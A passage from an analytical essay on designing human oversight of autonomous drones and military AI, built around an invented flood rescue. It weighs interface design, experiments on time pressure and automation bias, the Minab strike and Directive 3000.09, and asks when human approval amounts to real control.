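At nine o'clock the operator has selected the first two variables, and the schedule puts the north bank first. When the care home loses its generator, she also selects "frail people" and asks for a new schedule, which puts the care home first. If she could select only one variable and chose "frail people", the planner would ignore distance and might send a drone across town for one frail person when there were ten others nearby.

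Clare and colleagues cite an earlier finding that operators who plan drone routes think more about overall goals than about numerical optimisation. A tick box marked "frail people first" is therefore probably better than a slider that sets a weight of 0.35. The screen should also show what the new schedule postpones, because the user can't work that out from a tick box.

The planner can only weigh variables that somebody has built into it. If no variable covers buildings without power, the operator can't tell the planner that they matter, and she has to add the care home to the schedule herself. (Users of software agents can edit a plan in much the same way.)

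### Interrupting without switching off

Some changes should last only a few minutes. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) uses "intervention" to mean a temporary change to an automated process, after which the system returns to normal. He ranks interventions by mental effort, which he thinks depends mainly on how much planning they need. The flood examples are invented.

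| Level | What the operator does | In the flood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses the system or rejects a decision for a while | Holds a drone while a helicopter passes |
| 2 | Takes over by hand or changes one decision | Flies a drone round the church tower |
| 3 | Changes data, a threshold or a rule for the present task | Raises the heat threshold over a street with warm chimneys |
| 4 | Makes a change to find out what it does | Lowers the threshold over one street to see whether the drone has been missing people |
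| 5 | Makes a change that takes effect later | Closes the river to drones from three o'clock, when the boats arrive |
| 6 | Changes several connected processes and allows for side effects | Moves two drones to the care home and checks which streets that leaves uncovered |

After an emergency stop, somebody has to restart the system. Herrmann gives the example of truck drivers who switch off an automatic brake assistant because it brakes needlessly when cars join the motorway in front of them. Some forget to switch it on again. An intervention button would instead suspend the assistant for a set time, then turn it back on and signal that it had done so.

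Automatic resumption prevents that kind of forgetting, but if a drone holds for two minutes and the helicopter stays for three, the drone will fly into the helicopter's path. Herrmann's first level also allows the operator to wait for a change in the situation instead of setting a time, which is safer in this case. The drone should resume when she confirms that the airspace is clear, and her screen should keep showing that it is on hold so that she doesn't forget it.

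Herrmann also wants an interface to make clear when an intervention starts and ends, and who has control during it. The operator should be able to end the intervention quickly, undo its effects where necessary and record why she intervened. If she keeps making the same intervention, somebody should consider a permanent change. He gives the example of an office coffee machine, which could ask whether a stronger setting is for this cup or for every cup from now on.

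The ranking is useful as a checklist of controls but a poor guide to how long each takes to use. Flying round a tower requires little planning but might take the operator a minute, while changing a threshold might take ten seconds. The levels also overlap. Herrmann puts the command "slow down" at level 2 and driving slowly through beautiful scenery at level 3. He derived the levels from a theory of how people plan their actions, not from experiments, and writes that nobody has yet built a complete intervention interface that researchers could test.

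### The US Army's research agenda

In a 2024 research agenda, Madison and colleagues propose that staff in military command posts should be able to guide planning software in several ways at once. The software would suggest complete plans, and the staff would improve them through language, demonstrations, corrections and constraints. No one has tested the proposed system.

In the flood, the operator might type "get to the care home before the water does" and receive three plans. She might then demonstrate a better route for one drone by drawing it, correct another drone's landing point by moving it off a weak roof, and add a constraint by marking the helicopter corridor as closed.

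Each kind of input suits a different kind of knowledge, so an operator would benefit from having all four. But combining them in one learning system is an open problem, as Madison and colleagues acknowledge. If she types "hurry" and then draws a slow route, the software has to determine whether she has changed her mind about speed or knows of a hazard on the fast route. Constraints are probably the safest input when time is short, because the software can check whether a path enters the corridor without having to infer what she meant.

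A command post also has people at several levels, from the commander to the staff who direct individual units. Madison and colleagues note that existing hierarchical learning methods usually have only two levels and accept human feedback at only one. They also leave open how to give each person the information that suits their role.

### How much to show

At about four words a second, a 40-word explanation takes ten seconds to read, longer than the eight seconds the operator had before the power line. If each of her six drones sent one such explanation a minute, she would spend all her time reading.

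In *Delegation and transparency*, Miller (2014) argues that an automated system usually can't save a person mental work if that person has to know everything it is doing and why. He proposes that what the person delegates should determine what the system reports. For example, a drone searching a street as ordered needs only a short label, but a drone that has left its street should report this and explain why. This is a good rule for reducing clutter, but it won't reveal an out-of-date order, such as the one that keeps the drones on the north bank after the care home loses power.

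The experimental evidence doesn't show that more detail always adds to workload. In Clare and colleagues' experiment, operators who could adjust several objectives had better situation awareness and more spare mental capacity than those limited to one. But the first group could use the extra information to change the schedule, so the result is weak evidence about explanations that an operator can only read. People may still prefer help that appears only when they need it, as most did in Mannan's flight simulator.

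Time pressure also narrows people's attention to the most noticeable cues, according to Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026) in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*. They recommend fitting the amount of information to the situation and building explanations into the work so that they take little effort to absorb. Their guidelines come from earlier research and expert workshops, not from a new experiment. Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, add that too much information can tire people into leaving decisions to the machine. A detailed display meant to keep the operator in charge could therefore make her more likely to accept whatever the software suggests.

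A reasonable compromise is to show the operator a reason in five or six words and let her tap it for the full explanation when she has time. "Leaving Mill Street: battery low" takes about a second to read.

### Showing confidence

Feldman and colleagues argue that an intelligent weapon system must be able to signal when its confidence is low, and must not simply freeze. They don't test a display that meets this requirement.

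A percentage on its own can mislead. An operator who sees "90%" beside a drone may read it as the chance that a person is on the roof, when it is the chance that the warm shape is alive. A more useful label would be "Alive: likely. Child or dog: unsure. Image blurred." This shows the operator what is still uncertain and that a lower pass might help.

The display also needs a sensible threshold for flagging uncertainty. If it marks every estimate below 95 per cent confidence in amber, all six drones may be amber for most of the flood, and she will stop noticing the colour. No threshold helps when a system is confident but wrong, because the label looks the same as when it is right.

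### Previews and undo

A preview shows the next action before it happens. In the robotics competition, Johnson and colleagues' operator moved a virtual arm on the screen to show where the real arm should go. The virtual arm turned green if the robot could reach that position and red if it couldn't, so the operator didn't waste time on impossible commands. Green didn't mean the grip would hold, though. A preview shows only what the software predicts, so if the drones' map is missing a power line, the preview will draw a clear path through it.

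Previews suit decisions that can wait at least several seconds. A drone that detects a wire should brake first and show its proposed detour once it is hovering.

Undo takes less time than confirmation when mistakes are rare. Suppose the operator makes 40 corrections in a morning and gets two of them wrong. If the interface asks "Are you sure?" every time and she takes three seconds to answer, she loses two minutes. If it acts at once and each undo takes five seconds, she loses ten seconds. This invented example leaves out whatever the drones do before she notices a mistake. Confirmation is still worth three seconds for an action she can't reverse, such as dropping the only life jacket.

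An undo button may also reverse the wrong thing. Suppose the operator removes the Mill Street roof from the list, lowers the second drone, and then hears that the family is on the roof. A button that reverses her latest input would send the second drone back up and leave the roof off the list. She needs a short list of recent changes, with a separate undo for each. Even then, restoring the roof won't recover the time and battery the drones have used elsewhere.

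### Alerts that compete for attention

The National Academies committee notes that people are most likely to miss events that are rare, unexpected, inconspicuous or outside the centre of their vision. An alert can draw a person's attention to such an event, but it also takes attention away from something else. Chiou and Lee point out that even a fast response from an AI system can do harm if it interrupts the person at the wrong moment.

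Many screens list the newest alert first. Suppose one drone reports that a swimmer will drift out of view in 20 seconds, and just afterwards another reports that its battery will last ten more minutes. The battery alert is now at the top, and if the operator spends 15 seconds on it, she has five seconds left for the swimmer. Sorting alerts by the time remaining would put the swimmer first, and the battery alert could wait silently until she had finished.

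The interface should also merge alerts that have the same cause. When a squall hits all six drones, the operator might need only 20 seconds to handle one alert that reads "Wind too strong for all drones. Hold or return?", instead of 20 seconds for each drone. The interface should still let her treat one drone differently, in case the wind is pushing it towards the church tower.

### One correction on two interfaces

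At half past nine, the rescue commander phones the operator to say that the care home has lost its generator and two drones should go there at once. All the times below are invented and are measured from when the operator hangs up.

On the poor interface, the operator has six video windows, a separate map and a list of waypoints (positions to fly to) for each drone.

| Step on the poor interface | Seconds |
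|---|---|
| 1. Compares the videos with the map to find the two nearest drones | 25 |
| 2. Looks up the care home's coordinates | 10 |
| 3. Pauses the first drone | 3 |
| 4. Deletes its remaining waypoints | 10 |
| 5. Types in the coordinates | 12 |
| 6. Confirms the change | 5 |
| 7–10. Repeats steps 3 to 6 for the second drone | 30 |
| 11. Watches both videos to check that the drones have turned | 15 |
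| Total | 110 |

The better interface has one map with a label for each drone, a set of plays and a preview.

| Step on the better interface | Seconds |
|---|---|
| 1. Taps the care home on the map | 3 |
| 2. Chooses the play "search first, two drones" | 3 |
| 3. Reads the preview, which shows both new paths and "Bridge Street waits 14 min" | 6 |
| 4. Accepts | 1 |
| 5. Checks that both drones' labels have changed | 4 |
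| Total | 17 |

The better interface saves six steps and 93 seconds. At 5 metres a second, a drone flies 465 metres in that time. The operator is also away from the other four drones for 17 seconds instead of nearly two minutes.

The preview adds six seconds, but it shows her that Bridge Street will have to wait. If she knows that someone there is in danger, she can choose a different drone before anything moves. With the poor interface, she might not learn of the delay until the Bridge Street caller rings back.

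The slower method also leaves the planner's priorities unchanged. When the planner next updates its schedule, it may send both drones back to the north bank, and she will have to start again. The play puts the care home at the top of the shared list, so the planner uses the new order.

She should still be able to set waypoints by hand, because the planner might reject the care home for a bad reason, such as an old map that shows a crane beside it. In the hose runs at the robotics competition, the operator gave 99 per cent of arm commands through the virtual arm and the rest by controlling individual joints. Johnson and colleagues report that without those few joint commands, they would have failed three of the five runs.

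## When a person's approval counts as control

Designers and officials often treat a required approval as proof that a person is in control. If a system can't act until someone agrees, it seems to follow that it never does anything a person hasn't judged acceptable. But this follows only if four premises hold:

1. The person has the information that matters to the decision.
2. The person has time to judge it.
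3. The person can form a view independent of the system's.
4. The person can refuse, and refusing changes what happens.

Suppose a drone carrying the only life jacket finds a man clinging to a lamp post and requests approval to drop it. The operator may not know that a woman is in deeper water two streets away. She may have three seconds before the current takes the man out of reach. Her screen may show "Drop: recommended" in green before she has looked at the picture. Or she may refuse and receive the same request a minute later. In each case she can only approve or refuse, and if she approves, the log will record that a person made the decision.

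Sometimes a person's decision does meet all four conditions. Military Times reports an example given at a congressional hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. In Kirkuk in 2004, Nick Ellison, an American squad leader, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison had seen the man's face for himself, no machine had labelled the men as targets, and his soldiers obeyed him.

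### Time to judge, and a view of one's own

Time pressure and independent judgment are hard to separate, because a person in a hurry may see the system's answer before forming their own. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) tested both in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, with online participants who played doctors treating aliens. For each puzzle, participants used a set of rules and an alien's symptoms to choose a medicine. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent.

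Some participants saw the recommendation with the puzzle. Others had to answer first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Some also had a timer with a suggested limit of 60 seconds per puzzle, but they could take longer. The table shows the results for the 316 people in the second of two experiments. Choosing a second-best medicine counted as half right.

| | Seconds per puzzle | Accuracy | Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong or second-best |
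|---|---|---|---|
| No clock, no advice | 86 | 0.66 | |
| No clock, advice first | 76 | 0.77 | 41% |
| No clock, own answer first | 79 | 0.79 | 36% |
| Clock, no advice | 44 | 0.51 | |
| Clock, advice first | 41 | 0.74 | 59% |
| Clock, own answer first | 55 | 0.76 | 44% |

Time pressure made people significantly more likely to follow poor advice when they saw the advice first. But accuracy under time pressure hardly depended on the order, because following the AI also saved people from their own mistakes. A designer who only wants good average results could therefore show the advice first and save 14 seconds per puzzle. But if the approver is there to catch the AI's mistakes, average accuracy is the wrong measure, and the extra 14 seconds may be worth it.

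The measure of overreliance is imperfect, because a participant might have chosen the same bad medicine without advice. In the other experiment, 159 people each worked both with and without time pressure, and the time pressure did not significantly increase overreliance. People who started under time pressure kept working faster after it was removed, which may have made the two conditions harder to compare. If the same thing happens at work, one rushed hour could affect how an approver behaves for the rest of the shift.

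The half of participants who followed poor advice least did better than either the AI alone or people without it, while the other half did not. Asking participants to answer before seeing the AI's advice seemed to help the second group most. It raised their accuracy on hard puzzles under time pressure from 55 to 70 per cent, though this comes from an exploratory analysis.

In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) distinguished the time people had before their first answer from the time they had afterwards to weigh the AI's suggestion. Participants did spatial reasoning tasks and estimated how many objects they saw. The effect of the time before the first answer depended on the task. People were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to make the final decision.

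The participants had already answered for themselves and generally stuck to their first answers, so this result may not contradict the idea that hurry makes people defer to machines. People short of time may keep whichever answer came first, which could explain both experiments. For an approver who sees the recommendation first, that is the system's answer. Neither experiment tests this explanation directly, and people who follow more suggestions do not necessarily follow more wrong ones.

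Asking people to think first takes time they may not have. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), Jiayin Zhi and colleagues had people write an argumentative essay in 10 or 30 minutes. Some could use a language model throughout, some only in the first or last third of the time, and some not at all, according to Fu's article for the University of Chicago. With 10 minutes, people who had the model from the start wrote better essays. With 30 minutes, the trend was reversed. This suggests that an "answer first" rule suits decisions with some time to spare, though writing a good essay isn't the same as catching a system's errors.

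However, more time does not guarantee scrutiny. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments in which people answered reasoning questions and could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some questions and wrong on others. In the second experiment, 228 people had 30 seconds for each question and 257 had no time limit. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 72.3 per cent of the time with the limit and 74.6 per cent without it.

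The time limit reduced accuracy but did not make people follow wrong advice more often. When people had no chatbot, it cut the share of correct answers from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent, partly because running out of time counted as a wrong answer. Gupta (2026), in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, claims that the limit roughly tripled the odds of surrendering to a faulty AI, but Shaw and Nave's rates for that experiment show no such increase. People followed about three quarters of the wrong advice even without a time limit.

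Motivation and feedback helped more than time. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the wrong advice, while the other participants rejected 20.0 per cent. Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes the findings as significant for anyone managing people, but the participants had chosen to consult the chatbot, whereas an approver has to deal with whatever the system proposes.

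*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment with the shortest decisions. Seventeen people wore headsets that showed a drone's view of the ground in poor visibility. They had about two and a half seconds to decide whether each object was a target, while the colour of a marker showed the software's answer. One version of the software was faster but less accurate than the other. When the software was wrong, people were right 50.2 per cent of the time with the faster version and 61.1 per cent with the slower one.

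Judging by their scores, participants must have resisted about half of the false markers in the fast version, since anyone who obeyed them all would have scored zero. Baker and colleagues' term for this response, "blind compliance", is therefore too strong. The two versions differed in accuracy as well as speed, so the experiment can't show how much the delay itself helped.

The results so far come from live participants, but Baker and colleagues' team results come from a simulation that combined the recorded answers of people who had worked alone. When the software gave false answers, simulated teams of eight were right 74.1 per cent of the time with the fast version and 100 per cent with the slow one. Adding the participants' brain signals raised the fast version's figure to 81.8 per cent. No real team has tried this, and the 11.7 million simulated decisions are all based on the same 17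 people.

The simulation does illustrate why adding another approver adds little when everyone relies on the same screen. If three people each accept a false recommendation 40 per cent of the time, for unrelated reasons, all three will accept it only 6.4 per cent of the time. If they accept it because they have all seen the same misleading marker, the figure could be as high as 40 per cent.

### Whether the approver has the right information

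Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence from many sources to identify and rank targets. The US military used it in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* cites reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 within 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, said AI had helped shorten work from hours or days to seconds.

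On the first day, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports that at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12. US military investigators have said that American forces probably carried out the strike. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. According to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, the school had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school had its own website.

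How much AI contributed is still unclear. Gupta cites *Washington Post* reports that the school was on an American target list, that the military used Maven to suggest and rank targets, and that a preliminary review pointed to an intelligence error about the location. But a former senior defence official warned the *Post* against assuming that Maven had proposed the school, because the site had probably been on target lists for years.

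The Pentagon had not released its findings by the September hearing. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) still described Maven's role as an open question on 2 October. It cites a Bloomberg report that Palantir has upgraded the system to recheck its underlying intelligence before making recommendations. The upgrade suggests that outdated intelligence is a recognised weakness, but doesn't show that Maven proposed the school as a target.

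If the preliminary account is right, more time might not have saved the school. An approver with an hour, an open mind and full authority to refuse could still have approved the strike, because the file described a military building. To find the mistake, the approver would have needed information from outside the file, such as a recent photograph or the school's website.

Keating also describes a CNN report of 18 September about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to CNN's sources, the US military was preparing to board the ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The intelligence report was "entirely false" because an analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo. Military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the error. One source thought the incident had almost started a war.

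Keating calls this a textbook example of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated information too much and overlook signs that it is wrong. That conclusion is premature because, as he also points out, CNN did not report how the analyst used AI, and an analyst can misread a cargo list without AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there have always been officers who didn't question their sources, but she thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from.

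### Whether a refusal has any effect

The forces near the Chinese ship apparently still had time to call off the boarding after someone found the error. An approver can't call off an action if it is over before doubts arise, or correct the decision if the system has already left only bad options.

War on the Rocks describes a "triage trap", in which software decides which options a commander sees. An officer may be free to reject any target on a list but unable to see the targets the software left out or other uses for the same aircraft. In the flood, the family who most needs help might be on a sixth roof that the software doesn't show the operator. She could refuse to send a drone to any of the five roofs on her screen, and each refusal would take effect, but none would get a drone to that family.

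Refusing can also be costly for the person who does it. An officer who rejects a target may have to explain why, while approving takes one click and agrees with the system. This asymmetry grows with the number of requests. Keating cites a report by *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that identified suspected Hamas members, even though it was wrong up to 10 per cent of the time. If people approve everything such a system proposes, its error rate becomes the error rate of the whole process. (Anthropic's paid testers, who had nothing to fear from refusing, approved most of the dangerous commands put in front of them.)

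The public evidence about the two American cases is thin, as a comparison with the four premises shows.

| Premise | Minab school | Chinese ship |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant information | Probably out of date | False, according to CNN's sources |
| Time to judge | Unknown | Enough for someone to find the error |
| Independent view | Unknown | Someone reached one, by an unknown route |
| Effective refusal | Unknown whether anyone objected | The boarding apparently did not go ahead |

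At the hearing, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn argued that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She wants tests to include realistic time pressure and to check whether operators can interrupt the system. Such tests could fill in some of the unknowns in the table. They would need to include false recommendations, as the experiments above did, because agreeing with correct recommendations doesn't show whether an approver checked them.

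### The case against approval at machine speed

An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief makes the strongest case that a person can approve an AI's output without controlling it. It argues that repeating the AI's work defeats much of the purpose of using AI, but if the person doesn't repeat it, there is much less reason to have them there. The piece also argues that review can be a handicap, because the whole process has to wait for a human decision however fast the AI gathers and analyses information.

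Its main example is software security. An industry tracker measures the average time between a vulnerability's disclosure and the first observed attack that uses it. That time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. If a defender's AI writes a patch in minutes but no one approves it until morning, an attacker may get in overnight.

People can also die while a system waits for approval. Another essay in The Cipher Brief describes Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor drone that can destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. Suppose 60 attack drones arrive within five minutes, and one operator needs ten seconds to approve each interception. She can approve only 30, and the other 30 get through. If she approves them faster without looking, she no longer exercises the judgement that the approval was meant to secure.

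The argument about repeating the AI's work is less convincing, because checking a result can take much less effort than producing it. An analyst can look up a building's website without repeating Maven's analysis. The first piece accepts that reviewers sometimes catch errors that AI is bad at recognising, though it claims that such errors are becoming rarer. Its dilemma applies mainly to reviewers who have only the information the system has already used.

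A large number of recommendations doesn't make review impossible either. The essay on Ukraine reports that a platform called Avengers can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, and its writers worry that exhausted staff will approve targets they can't properly assess. At five minutes each, 12,000 checks would take 1,000 hours, or a 40-hour week for 25 people. An army might not have 25 trained people to spare, but it would then be choosing how many staff to assign to checking.

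Acting without approval is easiest to justify when the threat is easy to recognise, waiting does immediate harm, and a mistake does little damage or can be reversed. A software repair that the defender can remove may meet all these conditions. An interceptor used over open country comes close to meeting them. A planned missile strike on a building does not, because the building will usually still be there in an hour and nobody can undo the strike.

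### The case for redesigning oversight

The War on the Rocks article accepts that current forms of review can't keep up when a thousand strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each targeting decision. But it concludes that militaries should redesign oversight, because restraint helps democracies keep their allies, public support and moral authority.

The 86 seconds is an average interval between strikes, and doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target. If 20 teams had worked in parallel around the clock, each team would have had nearly half an hour per target. Planners may also have reviewed many of the targets long before the war. The figure is still a good reason to ask the Pentagon how many people reviewed the targets and for how long.

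The argument is strongest for decisions that no set of rules can settle. In British doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. In the article's example, an enemy commander is a lawful target but is also taking part in secret ceasefire talks. He is about to move, and a strike would probably end the talks. Somebody has to weigh killing him against the chance of peace, and take responsibility for the choice.

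The proposed redesign would use AI to support that judgement. Software could find similar past decisions and warn of trouble with allies. A second AI could look for legal, ethical and strategic objections to each recommendation as it arrives. This would give people reasons to refuse that they might not have had time to find themselves.

A second AI helps only if it can detect something the first one missed. If both rely on a database that lists a school as a naval building, the second has no better basis for catching the error than the first. The designers would have to give it separate sources, such as recent images and public websites. Arguing with the software also takes time, a drawback acknowledged in the article, and could use up the time the AI saved.

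Improving oversight also requires feedback, as Shaw and Nave's third experiment suggests. At the hearing, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called for reviews after strikes to check whether AI had identified the targets correctly. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties include any AI involvement. The Pentagon is poorly equipped to do either. In May, its inspector general found that the department's civilian-harm programme had lost staff and the funding for its data platform.

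Both sides think that routine approval at high speed gives little control, so they disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The case for redesign is more persuasive for planned strikes, where someone can add information and often time. Redesign offers less to an operator facing 60 incoming drones, who has no time to read an objection from a second AI.

### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, a term from debates about autonomous weapons. Neither condition requires a person to approve each action.

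- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: an outcome leads back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted these conditions from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people control what they do if their actions come from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. Someone who flinches at a loud noise doesn't control the movement, because no reason would have stopped it.

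An interceptor could meet both the tracking and tracing conditions without anyone approving each shot. It would satisfy tracking if its commander wanted to stop attack drones and spare airliners, and the interceptor reliably told them apart. It would satisfy tracing if the officer who set its rules knew how it could fail and accepted responsibility.

The strike on Minab probably failed on tracking. Admiral Cooper's command has said that people always make the final decision about what to shoot, and those people presumably had strong reasons not to hit a school. But the process as a whole did not respond to the fact that the building was a school. A person can therefore approve a strike even when tracking fails, and tracking can also succeed without anyone's approval.

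Tracing depends partly on records. The War on the Rocks article notes that after a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021, investigators could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed. Joseph Chapa, a scholar of military ethics, told the hearing that more complex AI can make this difficult. If investigators can't find out why a system recommended a target, they will struggle to establish who should have known better.

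The conditions are harder to apply than a rule about approval. They don't specify how reliably a system must respond to reasons, or whose reasons count when the commander and the fire chief disagree. A designer could also satisfy tracing months after leaving the project, without being able to stop the system. But asking whether the conditions are met is more useful than asking whether somebody pressed a button, and an organisation can do so before an accident.

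### The moral crumple zone

Approval can also make the wrong person look responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a complex automated system, the nearest person may take the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

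One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. The pilots made serious mistakes, but they also had to take over suddenly from automation that had done most of the flying, a situation Bainbridge had warned about in 1983. Blaming only the pilots would leave that arrangement unchanged.

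A required approval makes it easy to assign blame in this way because it records who approved and when. If the operator approves a drone's descent from a three-minute-old map, the log will show her approval more clearly than the map's age. The published story of the Chinese ship carries the same risk because it centres on one analyst and leaves out the tool, the training and the people who passed the report on.

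A person who had good information and plenty of time but approved a strike without looking still deserves blame. The War on the Rocks article also points out that commanders have an incentive to want good safeguards because their careers, and possibly their freedom, are at risk. That incentive works best on people who can change the process, such as those who decide how many targets each reviewer handles.

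### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and updated it in 2023. Its central rule is that the design of a weapon system must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The directive does not require a person to approve every lethal action, though people often read it that way. The judgment may concern how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and the appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation.

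The directive distinguishes three kinds of weapon system by what the operator does:

| Kind of system | The operator's part |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the target or group of targets that the weapon may attack |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Watches the weapon choose and attack targets, and can stop it |
| Autonomous | Activates the weapon, which can then choose and attack targets without further input |

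Weapons must go through realistic tests, including against opponents who adapt. They must complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If they can't, they must stop or seek further input. Certain autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before the military uses them. The deputy secretary can waive that review if there is an urgent military need.

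The directive covers weapon systems, but software that recommends targets is not itself a weapon, and a cruise missile that flies to coordinates chosen by a person does not select its own target. A strike could therefore involve a lot of AI and still raise few questions under the directive's rules for autonomous weapons. The directive's definitions focus on who selects the target and barely address whether that person had good information or a real chance to disagree with the software.

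### Limits set before action

Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, by Elise Annett and James Giordano, proposes moving human judgement earlier. In their view, approval of a strike comes too late, because algorithms may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets. Approving every earlier step would be too slow. They would instead translate the commander's intentions into constraints and priorities that shape all the software's decisions.

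One model represents a system's behaviour as a spectrum of frequencies. Low frequencies stand for parts of the behaviour that change slowly, such as the aim of the mission, and high frequencies for those that change quickly, such as reactions to local events. A weighting function sets how strongly each part affects what the system does. It would normally preserve the aim, and would strengthen or weaken the faster reactions as circumstances changed.

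The model does not specify how to turn an intention into numbers, which is the hard part. How fast something changes is also a poor guide to how much it matters. When the care home loses its generator, the aim of the search has to change within minutes. A system that protects the original aim from sudden changes could keep the drones on the north bank. Annett and Giordano allow the weights to depend on context, but someone must decide beforehand which contexts should change them. They present no test of the idea.

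Simple limits are easier to assess. Before take-off, the operator could close the helicopter corridor, ban descents within 20 metres of a power line and reserve the life jacket for someone in the water. She can set these limits calmly, with advice from the rescue commander. They apply to all six drones at once, even while she is on the phone. For dangers that people can foresee and software can detect, such limits give her more control than a request she has three seconds to answer.

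The family in the rowing boat is a harder case because the drone they are following is about to return to base across a weir, and nobody set a limit for this. The result depends on how the designers chose to handle situations the limits don't cover.

| Rule for anything the limits don't cover | What the drone does | What the family does |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | Flies home across the weir | Follows it towards the weir |
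| Stop | Hovers above the water | Waits below, in the current |
| Stop and ask | Hovers and sends a request | Waits in the current until the operator answers |

Stopping to ask is probably best, but it brings back the queue, the short deadline and the approval that the limits were meant to replace. It also works only if the drone detects something unusual. A drone whose camera points forwards may never see the boat behind it, and can then lead the family over the weir while staying within every limit. The directive's rule that a weapon must stop or seek input has the same weakness, because the weapon first has to detect that it can no longer do what its commander intended.

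How well limits work also depends on the system's information. A ban on attacking schools would not have protected the school in Minab if the database listed it as a military building. Commanders might have done more by forbidding strikes on any fixed site that had not been freshly checked in the past month. That rule would have flagged an old file without anyone having to foresee that part of a naval base would become a school.

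Such a rule would take time, but the delay may be manageable. In an invented example, if 150 of 1,000 targets had old files and each check took ten minutes, the work would take one analyst 25 hours, or five analysts five hours. A real check might take much longer, but a military that chooses when to start a war can do much of this work beforehand, without slowing any strike on the day. Each check would need new evidence, because rereading the old file would update its date without showing whether the information was still correct.

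A bad limit can do more damage than a bad approval, because a wrongly approved target affects one strike, while a wrong rule about who counts as a target affects every strike that uses it. Mysyshyn warned the hearing that AI would not correct a system built on the assumption that certain demographic traits make someone a lawful target. Feldstein similarly noted that the machine works within whatever level of civilian harm commanders accept. People outside the command should therefore be able to examine the limits before anyone uses them.

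The essay on Ukraine recommends that militaries decide, for each type of mission, what role a person should play and what they give up by choosing it. It would reserve human approval for slow, high-stakes decisions and let supervised systems handle urgent, high-volume defence. That division is sensible, but the type of mission can't settle everything in advance, because a routine search can become a high-stakes decision, as it does when a family starts rowing after a drone.

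The operator therefore has to be able to change the limits while the drones are flying. If a caller on the riverbank tells her about the boat, she can draw a line upstream of the weir and forbid all six drones to cross it. The drone then turns back, and the family follows it. She has not approved any particular movement, and she could not have drawn the line at take-off because she did not yet know about the boat.

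## Whether human control improves results

The operator draws a line above the weir and turns one family back from danger. That correction was clearly worth making, but over a whole day she will also send drones to empty roofs and call them away from occupied ones. Whether her control leads to more rescues can only be judged by comparing the results with what would have happened without it, and the answer depends on what alternative is assumed.

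### Three comparisons

Suppose 100 people are stranded in the town, and researchers could run the same flood four times with different arrangements. The numbers are invented.

| Arrangement | People found |
|---|---|
| The operator alone, flying one drone by hand | 35 |
| The six drones alone | 60 |
| The operator and the drones, but she can't redirect them | 72 |
| The operator and the drones, and she can redirect them | 76 |

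When the operator has full control, she and the drones find 41 more people than she would alone, which shows only that the drones are useful. They find 16 more than the drones would alone, so adding a person is useful too. But 12 of those 16 come from things she does even when she can't redirect the drones, such as answering the phone and recognising a dog in a blurred picture. The other four come from her ability to redirect them.

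To isolate the value of control, an experiment has to compare the same operators with and without the ability to steer, using the same screens, drones and information. Even this comparison isn't perfect, because an operator who knows she can't change anything may stop paying attention.

The choice of comparison can reverse the conclusion. If the team with full control had found 68 people, it would still have beaten both the operator alone and the drones alone, and an evaluator could have called this a success for human control. But the same team found 72 people without the operator's redirections, so with them it would have found four fewer.

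### Complementarity

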